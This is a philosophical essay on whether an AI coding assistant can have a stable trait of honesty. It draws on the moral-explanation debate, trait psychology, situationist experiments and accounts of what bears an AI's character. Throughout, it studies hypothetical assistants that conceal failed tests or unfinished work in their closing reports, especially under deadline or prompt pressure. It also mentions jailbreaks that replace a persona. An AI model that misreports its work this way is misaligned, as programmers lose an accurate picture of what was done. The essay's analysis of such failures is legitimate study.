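Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that we explain things by moral facts all the time. Historians say, for example, that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon proposed testing such explanations by asking whether the thing explained would still have happened if the moral claim had been false. Hitler's depravity passes this test, because if he had not been depraved, he would have had quite different aims and attitudes and would not have done what he did. The wrongness of burning the cat also passes. For the act not to have been wrong, something else about it, such as the cat's pain, would have had to be different, and the observer would then probably not have condemned it.

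Harman answered that Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass, because it would give the same results if moral properties always accompanied the real causes but had no effects themselves. A case of Ned Block's, which McKitrick describes for another purpose, supports him. A metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. In this metal, electrical conductivity rises whenever thermal conductivity does, so the bomb would not have exploded without a rise in electrical conductivity. But only the thermal conductivity contributed to the explosion. Passing Sturgeon's test is therefore not enough to show that a property helped cause an outcome.

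Sturgeon has a reply that is not available for the rod. If an act's wrongness consists in natural facts such as the pain it causes, as a naturalist like Boyd would allow, then wrongness is not a second property that merely accompanies them. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether that kind of naturalism is true.

The descriptive part of "honest" is enough to explain what the assistant does and how people react, even if philosophers disagree about the evaluative part. Suppose we say that programmers trust the assistant because its candour is good. This explanation passes Sturgeon's test, since they would have trusted the assistant less if its candour had not been good, perhaps because it reported every failure to the firm's customers. But "because it gives them an accurate picture of the work" explains their trust just as well, and Harman and Sturgeon could both accept that explanation.

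### Two ways to read a trait score

Psychologists usually measure a trait by adding up responses. Testers could do the same for honesty by giving 500 coding assistants four kinds of task, recording how often each assistant is frank, and averaging the results. There are two quite different views of what the average would mean.

On the common-cause reading, the score estimates a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that accounts for correlations among observed responses. In the simplest version, an assistant's result on task *i* is:

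> *x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*T* + *e*ᵢ

Here *T* is the assistant's level of the trait, *λ*ᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the trait affects the result on task *i*, and *e*ᵢ is everything else that affects that result. If *T* and the results are on standard scales and the *e*'s are unrelated to *T* and to one another, the correlation between results on any two tasks is the product of their loadings. Among assistants with the same level of *T*, results on different tasks should be uncorrelated.

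Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for failed tests, 0.7 for unopened files, 0.6 for earlier mistakes and 0.5 for skipped steps. The model then predicts these correlations:

| | Unopened files | Earlier mistakes | Skipped steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unopened files | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Earlier mistakes | | | 0.30 |

The testers cannot see the loadings, but they can check whether the correlations fit a model with a single common cause and independent errors. There are three ways to divide four tasks into two pairs, and under this model, multiplying the correlations within the two pairs should give the same product each time. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. If the three products differed by more than sampling error could explain, the model would be wrong. Charles Spearman used this kind of pattern early in the twentieth century to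 argue for a general factor of intelligence.

On the summary reading, the score is an index, like a consumer price index, which rises when bread becomes more expensive but does not cause the increase. An honesty index could be useful to a firm choosing between assistants even if the four habits were unrelated. The index predicts no particular correlations among the habits, and it would be a mistake to use it to explain any of them. Boag's charge of circularity is entirely fair against someone who computes such an index and then cites it as a cause.

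Finding the predicted pattern would not prove that there is a common cause. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small, independent causes can produce Spearman's pattern if each task draws on a large sample of them and the samples overlap. Four habits of candour might similarly share dozens of minor causes, such as attention to error messages and a preference for complete lists, without any single trait of honesty producing them.

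*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) also warns that a latent variable that accounts for differences *between* individuals need not be a cause *within* any of them. For example, faster typists may make fewer mistakes than slower ones because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more. The correlation across typists is therefore a poor guide to how typing faster affects one typist's accuracy.

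The model of the 500 assistants has the same limits. It might show that assistants with a higher *T* are franker on all four tasks, but that would not establish that something called *T* operates inside the programmer's assistant when it writes its closing message. *T* might mostly reflect which company trained each assistant. Conversely, if all 500 were equally honest, as in Fileva's case of universal truthfulness, there would be no differences for a latent variable to explain, but each might still have a trait that explained its messages.

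### A trait against a list of habits

Evidence about what explains one assistant's messages must come mostly from that assistant. Suppose testers watch it on 300 occasions when it has something unwelcome to report: 100 failed tests, 100 unopened files and 100 mistakes in its own earlier answers. It is frank about 90 of each.

One hypothesis is that the assistant has a single tendency to correct whatever would mislead the programmer, and that this tendency succeeds 90% of the time. Another is that it has three separate habits, each of which works 90% of the time. Under both hypotheses, the probability of a frank message is 0.9 on every occasion in the record, so they fit it equally well, and a thousand more failed tests would not show which is right.

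They differ about situations that none of the three habits covers. The testers prepare five: a web page that the assistant needed would not load, it had to guess an exchange rate, it skipped a slow check, it overwrote a file by accident, and it copied code that it did not understand. The trait hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 that it will mention each of these. The list of habits gives no reason to expect more than the usual rate among assistants with no special habit of candour. Suppose that this rate is 20%. If the five outcomes are independent, the probabilities are as follows:

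| Frank messages out of five | If there is one trait | If there are three habits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.410 |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.328 |

Four frank messages would be about 51 times as likely under the trait hypothesis as under the list of habits. One frank message would be about 900 times as likely under the list as under the trait hypothesis. Three would provide little evidence for either over the other, although the tester might count a majority of frank messages as evidence of honesty.

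A defender of the list could respond to a good result by adding five more habits, which would then fit the data perfectly. But the original list gave no reason to expect those habits, whereas the trait hypothesis predicted the result and could have been proved wrong. The same standard applies to defenders of the trait. After seeing three frank messages, one of them might say that the trait is real but weakens in unfamiliar work, where it produces frank messages only 60% of the time. That version makes three frank messages nearly seven times as probable as the list does, but it deserves credit only if its defender proposed it before the test.

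The test situations should differ in more than minor details. Five more unopened files in different formats would only have retested one old habit. The testers should also choose the situations without first checking which ones the assistant handles well.

Even five frank messages out of five would show only that a common cause is more likely than three separate habits. That cause might still be talkativeness rather than honesty. To tell the two apart, the programmer could set a task in which a test fails, then ask whether all the tests passed and allow only a one-word answer. An honest assistant will answer "No," and the one-word limit keeps a talkative one from revealing the failure by accident in a long reply.

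## How consistent behaviour must be to count as a stable trait

The imagined assistant that was equally frank about failed tests, unopened files and its own mistakes was unusually consistent. Suppose instead that it reports 95% of its errors in short chats, where it answers one request at a time, but only 30% in long tasks, where it works alone for hours and sends a single message at the end. If both figures hold month after month, something about the assistant is stable, but whether that amounts to honesty depends on the kind of stability honesty requires. Psychologists have argued about the same question for people since the 1920s, and philosophers since the 1990s.

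### Four kinds of stability

| Kind of stability | What it would mean for the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Repetition in the same situation | It reports the same failed test nearly every time someone reruns the same task |
| Persistence over time | It reports such failures as often in December as in June |
| Consistency across situations | It also admits that a file would not open, and does so in long tasks as well as in chat |
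| Resistance to pressure or retraining | It still reports failures when a user presses for good news, or after further training on something else |

An assistant can have some of these kinds of consistency without the others. A model persists more or less automatically as long as nobody changes its weights, but the company may replace it overnight with a new model under the same product name. Even a model that stays the same may behave quite differently in chat than in long tasks.

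John Doris, one of the philosophers who doubt that most people have broad character traits, distinguishes repetition from consistency in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002). He calls a trait "robust" if it shows itself across a wide variety of relevant situations, including some that make it hard to show. Someone with a trait must show it in the relevant conditions with a probability markedly above chance, though not every time. How far above chance depends on the trait. Loyalty may require an almost unbroken record, while a compassionate person may respond to only some of the opportunities for compassion, and a few lapses may be enough to make someone a coward. Honesty seems closer to loyalty, since most programmers would call an assistant dishonest if it invented test results in only one task out of twenty.

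To be called honest, a model must above all behave honestly across different situations, because "honest" implies more than admitting to failed tests. The behaviour must at least be repeated, but it needs to persist only for the period the claim covers, since a man who becomes a swindler at fifty may have been honest at forty.

Honesty also requires some, but not unlimited, resistance to pressure. Curzer (2023) argues that if virtue required perfection, it would be no different from heroic virtue, and people who gave way only when doing so was excusable would not count as virtuous. Resistance to retraining is different, because a model that loses its candour in retraining may have been honest until then. A firm that plans to train the model further has good reason to ask about this resistance, but it is asking about the retrained model as much as the present one.

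### The evidence against broad traits

The earliest large body of evidence came from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who in the 1920s gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal with little apparent risk. In one kind of test, the researchers secretly recorded the children's answers, then returned the papers with an answer key so that the children could mark their own work. They could then see who had changed an answer.

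Hartshorne and May found that a child who was honest in one test was only somewhat more likely than other children to be honest in another. The average correlation between tests was about 0.23. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, this means 61.5% of those who were honest on the first are honest on the second, compared with 38.5% of those who cheated. They concluded that honesty was "a function of the situation" rather than something inside the child.

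In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that correlations between people's trait scores and their behaviour, or between their behaviour in one situation and another, rarely exceeded about 0.30. At that level, a linear relationship with one quantity accounts for only 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in the other. Mischel called the idea of broad behavioural traits "untenable", but later complained that readers had taken him to mean that people show no consistency at all.

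Situationism is the view that differences between situations explain more of people's behaviour than differences in character. Gilbert Harman and Doris used it against Aristotelian ethics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs their argument, if most people had traditional virtues or vices, experiments would show most people behaving accordingly, but experiments don't show this. They were especially impressed by how trivial the influences on people's conduct seemed.

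*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) reports an experiment with 40 students at a Princeton seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to record a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger, or on careers for seminary graduates. The researchers told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, others that the assistant was ready for them, and others that they were already late. On the way, every student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

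Five of the eight students with time to spare (63%) offered some kind of help, compared with ten of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and one of the ten who thought they were late (10%). An error in the random assignment had put too many students in the middle group, which left the other two small. The students' measured religious attitudes did not predict who would help. Of those preparing to speak about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. With so few students, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the topic had no effect.

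### How large and how reliable the effects are

Darley and Batson also expressed the effect of hurry as a correlation of −0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in whether students helped. That is only slightly stronger than a correlation of 0.30, though a fall from 63% to 10% looks far more impressive. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of other famous situational experiments into correlations and found values of roughly 0.30 to 0.40. If correlations this low are a reason to dismiss traits, they are almost as strong a reason to dismiss situations.

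This reply refutes the claim that situations are powerful and traits negligible, but it does not show that traits are strong. Doris can accept it, since he denies that situationists ever claimed near-perfect correlations between situations and behaviour. He also agrees that behaviour depends on how the person and the situation interact.

Some of the experiments are less reliable than others. In a study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this study had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. Critics have also raised serious doubts about Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners.

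In a laboratory experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Richard Philpot and colleagues later examined 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places in three countries, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. But the average incident had about 16 bystanders, and fewer than four of them intervened. Since most bystanders did not help, the recordings are weaker evidence against situationism than the 90.9% suggests.

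### Whether the experiments measured character

Darley and Batson observed each student in the alley only once, so their results cannot show how consistently any student behaved. *Character and Situation* (2017) makes this objection to experiments on mood and helping, arguing that character belongs to individuals and that comparing group averages cannot measure it.

Suppose 100 students take part in a larger version of the seminary experiment. Ten would help whether or not they were in a hurry, 37 would help in neither case, and 53 would help only if they had time. If all of them had time, 63 would help, and if all were late, 10 would. The results would look the same if the students were exactly alike, each with a 63% chance of helping when unhurried and a 10% chance when late. Only the first group contains ten students who can be relied on to help even when late, and researchers would have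 to observe the same students repeatedly to find them. A defender of character can therefore reply that the seminary results don't rule out stable helpfulness in some students. That reply does not work against Hartshorne and May, who tested the same children in several situations, so their results are harder to answer, though less dramatic.

Another reply is that the experimenter and the subject may have seen the situation differently. When Darley and Batson questioned the hurried students afterwards, almost all mentioned the man as possibly in need of help. Yet some had apparently not seen the scene as calling for an ethical decision at the time. Others seemed anxious and may have felt torn, because the experimenter was also relying on them to arrive promptly. If so, they were choosing between helping the man and helping the experimenter. *Errors about errors* (2002) likewise accepts the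 situationists' data for the sake of argument but denies that the experimental situations adequately tested anyone's traits.

In a test of honesty, a child who keeps a coin she finds on a desk may think that finders are entitled to keep things, even though the researcher records a theft. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, treat a disposition as a summary of how often someone performs acts of a certain category, and they note that some acts are better examples of a category than others. If a researcher averages clear cases of dishonesty with marginal ones, the results may correlate poorly even among children who are quite consistent about the clear cases.

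How much this reply helps depends on why the subject saw things differently. On John McDowell's account of virtue, which Doris cites, a virtuous person is reliably sensitive to the morally important features of her surroundings. Failing to notice that a groaning man may need help would then be a shortcoming in compassion, not an excuse for failing to help. And if we always let the subject decide which situations are alike, almost any behaviour will count as consistent.

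Many Aristotelians accept the evidence and reply that virtue is rare, as Aristotle himself thought. *Scepticism about Virtue and the Five-Factor Model of Personality* (Paris, 2017) argues that this answers only a weak version of situationism. On the strong version, most people also lack any consistent and stable traits from which virtues could develop. Paris replies that the traits in the five-factor model are both broad and sensitive to situations. Being in a cage with a bear predicts a person's fear better than her anxiety score does, but anxious people are still more fearful across many situations.

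Neither reply does much to support the programmer's claim that one particular model is honest. Even if honesty is real but rare, it doesn't follow that this model has it. Part of Paris's evidence also applies less well to models, because people's traits help to predict which situations they choose. A cautious person stays off dangerous roads, which makes her life more uniform than her reactions alone would. A coding assistant has less choice, because it mostly takes whatever work its users give it.

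### What averaging can and cannot rescue

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that a single act is a poor measure of a trait. An exam with a hundred questions measures a student's knowledge better than an exam with one, because luck with particular questions tends to cancel out. Similarly, a child's average over many tests of honesty should reveal more about the child's honesty than any one test.

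The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, gives the size of the improvement. Suppose each result is the sum of the child's general level and influences peculiar to that occasion. If any two results have a correlation of *r*, the general level accounts for a share *r* of the variation in single results, and the peculiar influences for the remaining 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* results leaves the variation due to the general level at *r* but reduces the rest to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The general level's share of the variation in the average is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to:

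> *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

This is also the expected correlation between the averages of two similar sets of *k* occasions. With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23, ten occasions give 2.3/3.07, or about 0.75, and twenty give 4.6/5.37, or about 0.86.

Predicting one new act is much harder. Averaging removes the luck from the record but not from the act that we want to predict. On the same assumptions, the correlation between an average of *k* occasions and a single new one is *r* / √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which can never exceed √*r*:

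| Occasions in the record | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Even complete records of children's past honesty would account for only 23% of the variation in what they do on the next test. A firm choosing an AI assistant for a year's work can reasonably rely on averages of its past behaviour, but those averages are much less help to a programmer who wants to know whether the assistant has left something out of tonight's closing message.

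The formula also assumes that the occasions are interchangeable. A model's average behaviour over twenty chats may predict its average over the next twenty very well, but still be a poor guide to its behaviour on long tasks.

Correlations also describe how individuals compare with one another, not how well each of them behaves. Suppose four assistants report 99%, 97%, 95% and 93% of their errors in chat, and 39%, 37%, 35% and 33% in long tasks. The correlation between the two settings is 1, even though every assistant fails to report most of its errors in long tasks, so a high correlation does not prove that any of them is honest. If the four were equally candid, there would be no differences to correlate. A low correlation among children or assistants therefore does not prove that each one is erratic.

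### Patterns within the inconsistency

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later developed a theory of what stays the same when behaviour changes, called the cognitive-affective personality system, or CAPS. The theory describes personality as an organised set of beliefs, desires, goals and abilities. Different features of a situation activate different parts of this set, which produces a stable profile of "if–then" patterns. At a summer camp, Mischel and his colleagues recorded how children behaved when a peer teased them, when a peer approached them and when an adult warned them. One child seldom became verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, while another reacted differently to teasing. Each child's behaviour varied across the situations in a way that was characteristic of that child.

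William Fleeson suggested describing a trait by the whole distribution of a person's behaviour. He asked people to report how they were acting at that moment, several times a day for two or three weeks. The same person might be talkative at lunch and silent a few hours later, but the average and spread of each person's behaviour changed little from one week to the next. On this view, an extravert acts extraverted more often than other people do, but not all the time.

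Three invented assistants show what each description adds to an average:

| Share of errors reported | In ordinary chat | When the user asks for good news | In long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 95% | 95% | 30% | 73% |
| Assistant Y | 95% | 30% | 95% | 73% |
| Assistant Z | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

X, Y and Z have the same average. Z's distribution differs from those of X and Y, which each have two high figures and one low one. Only the if–then profile shows that a programmer should watch X in long tasks and avoid asking Y for good news.

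A profile's usefulness depends on how it describes the situations. Mischel distinguished features that any observer could list, such as being at work or in a bowling alley, from features that matter to the person, such as hearing criticism, which can happen in either place. "Long task" is a feature of the first kind. The assistant might instead be affected by how much text separates the failed test from the closing message, in which case a chat with a huge pasted log could have the same effect as a long task.

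The psychologist John Johnson complained that CAPS merely puts new technical names on common-sense ideas about beliefs and desires. Even if he is right, the profiles are a useful way to record behaviour. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory does not settle whether people have broad traits or only narrow ones, and Harman and Doris could accept most of it.

### Local traits and mixed traits

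Doris thinks people have stable traits, but only "local" ones tied to particular kinds of situation. Someone might help every time in one situation and never in another that looks much the same. On his view, people seem more consistent than they are partly because we usually see them in a limited range of circumstances. Programmers who have used an AI assistant for months may have seen even less variety if they always gave it the same sort of work.

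Christian Miller argues that most people's traits are broad but mixed, combining morally good dispositions with bad ones. For example, a man might tell the truth even when it costs him money but lie whenever the truth would embarrass him. His behaviour would look inconsistent to anyone who sorted situations into home and work, but it would follow the same pattern in both.

If Miller is right, most everyday judgments that someone is honest or dishonest are false, because most people are neither. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* replies that the available evidence does not support a key prediction of Miller's theory, and suggests instead that our judgments of one another converge on real psychological properties. Agreement about an AI assistant is weaker evidence, because a hundred programmers may agree that it is honest only because they have all used it in the same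 setting, chat.

The assistant that reports 95% of its errors in chat and 30% in long tasks might have a local trait of candour in chat. Or it might have a mixed trait, such as reporting errors *unless the report would make the work look unfinished*, an exception that would apply more often at the end of a long task. When a user in chat asks, "Can I send this to the customer now?", we should expect the assistant to report errors if it has the local trait and to conceal them if it has the mixed one.

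### Honest in chat

A qualified claim about character can be true and useful. A colleague who is honest when unhurried but careless with the truth near a deadline has a real and fairly stable trait, and people who know this can ask her their important questions on a quiet day. Similarly, "this model is honest about its errors in chat" may be a better description than "honest" or "not honest". The qualified description is useful if a programmer can tell in advance whether the condition holds, as she usually can.

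Each added condition makes the claim safer by making it predict less. If every condition excludes half of the remaining situations, "honest in chat" covers half of the original range, while "honest in chat, in English, about Python code, in small projects, when the failure is on the last page of the log" covers about 3% of it. The longer claim may be true, but it hardly goes beyond a list of past observations.

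Some conditions on a trait, such as "in chat", also exclude the situations that would best test honesty. Doris calls a situation diagnostic if it is unfavourable enough to a trait that showing the trait there is evidence of having it. When May tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, Time magazine reported, 3% of them cheated even under the eyes of watchful teachers. "Honest when a teacher is watching" was true of nearly all the pupils, so it revealed very little about any one of them. Chat may be similar, because the programmer reads each reply as it arrives and can often spot the error herself. In a long task, nobody follows every step, so the assistant's report matters more. If the assistant is not candid there, "honest in chat" may still be accurate, but it leaves out most of what the programmer wanted to know.

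She can investigate the difference much as Darley and Batson did when they questioned their students afterwards. When the closing message of a long task leaves out a failed test, she could ask the assistant whether every test passed. If it correctly answers no, it still had access to the information, though like some of the students it may have recognised its importance only when asked. She could also rerun many such tasks with an added instruction to reread the test log before writing the closing message, without mentioning candour. If the share of failures it reports rises from 30% to 90%, most of the omissions happened because it lost track of the failures, and "honest but forgetful in long tasks" would be a fair description.

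If rereading the log makes no difference, but removing an instruction to finish by the evening does, pressure to appear finished is the more likely cause. The programmer should then repeat her chat tests with a deadline, because the description "honest in chat" may be true only without one.

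## Which part of an AI system the character belongs to

When the programmer describes her coding assistant as "honest in chat, when there is no deadline", she specifies when it is honest but not which part of the system is honest. Suppose she calls it honest on a Friday. Over the weekend the company adds "keep closing messages short and positive" to the system prompt, and a month later it replaces the model with a newer one under the same product name. If the assistant leaves more failures unmentioned after each change, she may have been wrong on Friday, or she may have been right about something that has since changed or is no longer in use, depending on what she was calling honest.

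She could have meant several things. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, reports that Douglas and colleagues distinguished six ways to draw the boundary of an AI: the weights, a single running instance, the collective of instances, the lineage of versions, the character, and the whole system with its surrounding software. Their experiments investigated whether models can take up these boundaries as their own and whether this affects what the models do. As Loi notes, a model's taking up a boundary does not prove that the boundary is correct. Five of the six matter most for the programmer's remark:

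| What is honest | The same honesty continues if | When the prompt changes | When a new version replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | the weights stay as they are | The honesty remains, though the prompt may mask it | The new weights need their own tests |
| One conversation | its later messages are as frank as its earlier ones | The honesty may end partway through | Philosophers disagree about whether the same participant carries on |
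| A persona | the same pattern of candour recurs, even in another conversation | The prompt may bring out a different persona | The honesty continues only if the new model produces the same pattern |
| The product | customers still get a true picture of the work | The product itself has changed and may be less honest | The honesty continues if the new combination of model, prompt and tools works as well |
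| A line of versions | each version is about as frank as the one before | One product's prompt makes little difference to the line | The honesty continues if the new version is as frank |

### Weights, products and versions

If the programmer meant the weights, the new instruction may mask their honesty but does not remove it. The same weights also have dispositions that she would not call honest. *The Pando Problem*, a forum post, points out that the weights behind a polite, helpful character called Claude could also support a sneaky one called Fraud. A claim that the weights are honest should therefore state which contexts it covers, such as the prompts that companies actually use.

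If she meant the product, the company changed the thing she was describing. A product may also contain more than one model. Suppose this one sends 80% of requests to a model that reports 95% of failures and the other 20% to a cheaper model that reports 50%. If tests fail equally often with both, the product reports 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86% of failures, though neither model has that rate. If the company starts dividing requests evenly, the product's rate falls to 72.5%, although neither model has changed.

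When several copies of a model work together, the group can lack a trait that every copy has. Suppose one copy runs the tests, the software cuts the log off after 1,000 lines, and another copy writes the closing message from what is left. Each copy discloses every failure it can, but the programmer never hears about the one on line 1,200.

A series of model versions can be honest in roughly the way a newspaper can be reliable even as its reporters change. If six versions in a row have each reported about 95% of failures, the seventh probably will too, provided the company still trains and tests for honesty. The disposition that makes this prediction reasonable belongs more to the company and its methods than to any one network. If the company drops its honesty tests to release versions faster, the earlier record becomes a less reliable basis for predicting how the next version will behave,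 even though no released model has changed.

Users may also care about one particular version and not accept a successor from the same company in its place. Loi reports that when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users objected to losing a model they found warmer and more familiar, and the company restored access. A study of 1,482 public posts about the protest found substantial evidence of personal attachment, as distinct from practical dependence.

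### One conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether the beliefs and desires are real. He identifies quasi-agents with virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than with abstract models or hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out Chalmers's reasons in *Where is the Mind?*. A model behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character. Hardware doesn't fit either, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive steps of one conversation, and a single server may handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is still one cart to the shopper even though it also runs on machines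 around the world.

Some products switch between a standard model and a reasoning model mid-conversation. Chalmers holds that the same quasi-agent continues, because the new model takes over the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin argue that, if there are minds here at all, a new one has replaced the old one. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each piece and uses them to produce later ones. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit," and a representation of "rabbit" was active in the network before the line began. Another server running the same weights can rebuild such results almost exactly from the transcript. A different model receives only the words, so if it took over after "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead.

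Switching models between the failed test and the closing message could matter in the same way. The first model might have been about to lead with the failure, while its replacement reads the same log and treats the failure as minor. If conversations with a switch turned out to be less frank than those either model handled alone, frankness would partly depend on something the transcript does not preserve.

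If each conversation is a separate bearer of character, a tester who runs a thousand conversations observes each bearer only once, much as Darley and Batson observed each student only once. But unlike the students, the conversations all start from the same weights and prompt, so the tester can use some of them to predict the rest. Those predictions depend on what the conversations share, which is a good reason to attribute the candour to the weights and prompt together. To learn about one particular conversation, the tester can save it just after the test fails and run the rest of it a hundred times.

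### Personas

A persona can recur in many conversations and can also lapse in the middle of one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how they and others at Anthropic think about personas. In their view, a network that learns to predict stories, speeches and forum discussions also learns to simulate the characters in them. Post-training then draws out and refines one character, the Assistant, which they distinguish from both the network that predicts its lines and the finished product. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs, goals and values to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a story, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network. They offer this as a useful working model and are unsure how much of the behaviour it explains.

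Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable pattern of dispositions that people can identify again and can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Suppose a coding assistant is frank at first, but the user gradually steers the conversation until it talks like a salesman and stops mentioning failed tests. If minds belong to conversations, one mind has changed its character. Similarly, most people think Phineas Gage was still the same person after an iron rod passed through his brain, although his friends said he was "no longer Gage". On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, a new mind has replaced the frank one. On their model-persona view, the frank mind consists of mechanisms in the running model, so the user can meet it again in another conversation. On all three views, the user can expect candour again if she starts a new conversation.

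Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on what makes a persona persist. They gave the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had begun speaking as a conscious being, then asked it ten times who it was. Every time, it answered that it was a "ghost in the machine". When they altered the stored intermediate results for the assistant's earlier messages, without changing the words, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. This is a preliminary result from one model, but it suggests that a persona persists through those stored results as well as the transcript.

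Attributing honesty to a persona also gives the assistant's defender a new excuse. If the assistant conceals a failure, she can reply that a different persona was writing. As with masks, she has to say beforehand which persona she means, and she must identify it by something other than its honesty. For example, she might specify the one that appears by default when a programmer asks for a patch. If that persona often conceals failures, it is not honest.

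It may also be unclear when one persona has replaced another. The model-persona view requires natural boundaries between personas, and Beckmann and Butlin find only partial evidence for them. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) think that a character can survive gradual drift, as a person survives growing up, but that a sudden "jailbreak", a prompt that defeats the model's training, may replace it with another. They locate characters in the exchange between user and model, so several models can sustain one character in turn. The assistant's honesty could therefore pass to a new model that carried on enough of the same dispositions, much as a series of men take on the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

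### Whether the bearer has to be settled

Loi generalises from cases like these to what he calls a double dissociation. The same character can occur in different bearers, since another model may reproduce it and a new conversation can show it without inheriting anything from the last one. The same bearer can also continue while its character changes, as when a conversation drifts. He concludes that a character can be real even if nobody has settled which individual, if any, has it. He starts from users' sense that a response is "so Claude", which still needs controlled testing, but the dissociation does not depend on it. He compares character to the guitarist David Gilmour's style, which listeners can recognise in a solo they have never heard and other guitarists can adopt.

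Honesty is harder to share than a style. Anyone who plays enough like Gilmour has his style, but a model can copy the assistant's phrases, such as "one honest caveat", and still leave out a failed test. To share the assistant's honesty, the model must also be disposed to make its messages match what happened. Loi's account allows for this, because he distinguishes familiar phrases from a broader organisation of tendencies. But testers will need more evidence to show that two models share a trait such as honesty than to show that they sound alike.

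His conclusion seems right about counting individuals. The programmer can predict that tomorrow's conversation will be frank without deciding whether she will be talking to the same individual as today. But she does need to know what has to stay the same for the candour to continue. She could find out by trying both models with both prompts. Suppose these are the shares of failures reported:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
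|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 70% |
| New model | 94% | 40% |

So her remark on Friday was true of the old model with its old prompt, and would have been about equally true of the new model with that prompt. The instruction to be short and positive lowers the old model's figure by 25 percentage points and the new model's by 54, so the product's current figure of 40% results from changing both the model and the prompt. None of this depends on how many individuals were involved.

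Some claims about honesty depend on which part of the system the character belongs to. If the assistant promises a programmer on Monday to mention every failure that week and conceals one on Tuesday in a new conversation, it has broken its word only if Tuesday's assistant is the one that promised. Someone who thinks the character belongs to a different assistant in each conversation may say that nobody broke a promise, though the programmer received a false assurance.

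### Playing an honest character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models in 2023 as playing roles, which suggests an objection to calling any model honest. An actor who plays the indecisive Hamlet may be quite decisive himself. Similarly, if the network merely plays an honest assistant, the honesty belongs to the character and gives a programmer no reason to trust the network.

Unlike an actor who plays Hamlet for an evening, a network that produces the same candid character whenever a test fails, across a wide range of contexts, has a stable disposition of its own to do so. The probability of a frank message is the same whether people call it honest or a performance of honesty, and the message has real effects either way. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* makes a similar point by contrasting language models with Frodo, who cannot respond to what a reader tells him.

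Keeling and Street think no actor stands behind an AI assistant's character, because the network has no coherent psychology apart from that character. They contrast this with an imagined player, Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Her friends can predict the Queen's behaviour from what Roberta wants and believes. Roberta's wants and beliefs also explain what happens when she breaks off to discuss the rules, so her friends don't need to credit the Queen with a mind of her own.

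Marks and colleagues report evidence on both sides of this question. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This counts against a hidden agent that pursues its own aims whenever the Assistant is absent. In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would pose an ordinary probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. When asked to continue the *user's* text, the model made the coin land heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Over 50 variants, the base model typically gave each outcome about even odds, so post-training had affected more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle whether the network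 has aims of its own.

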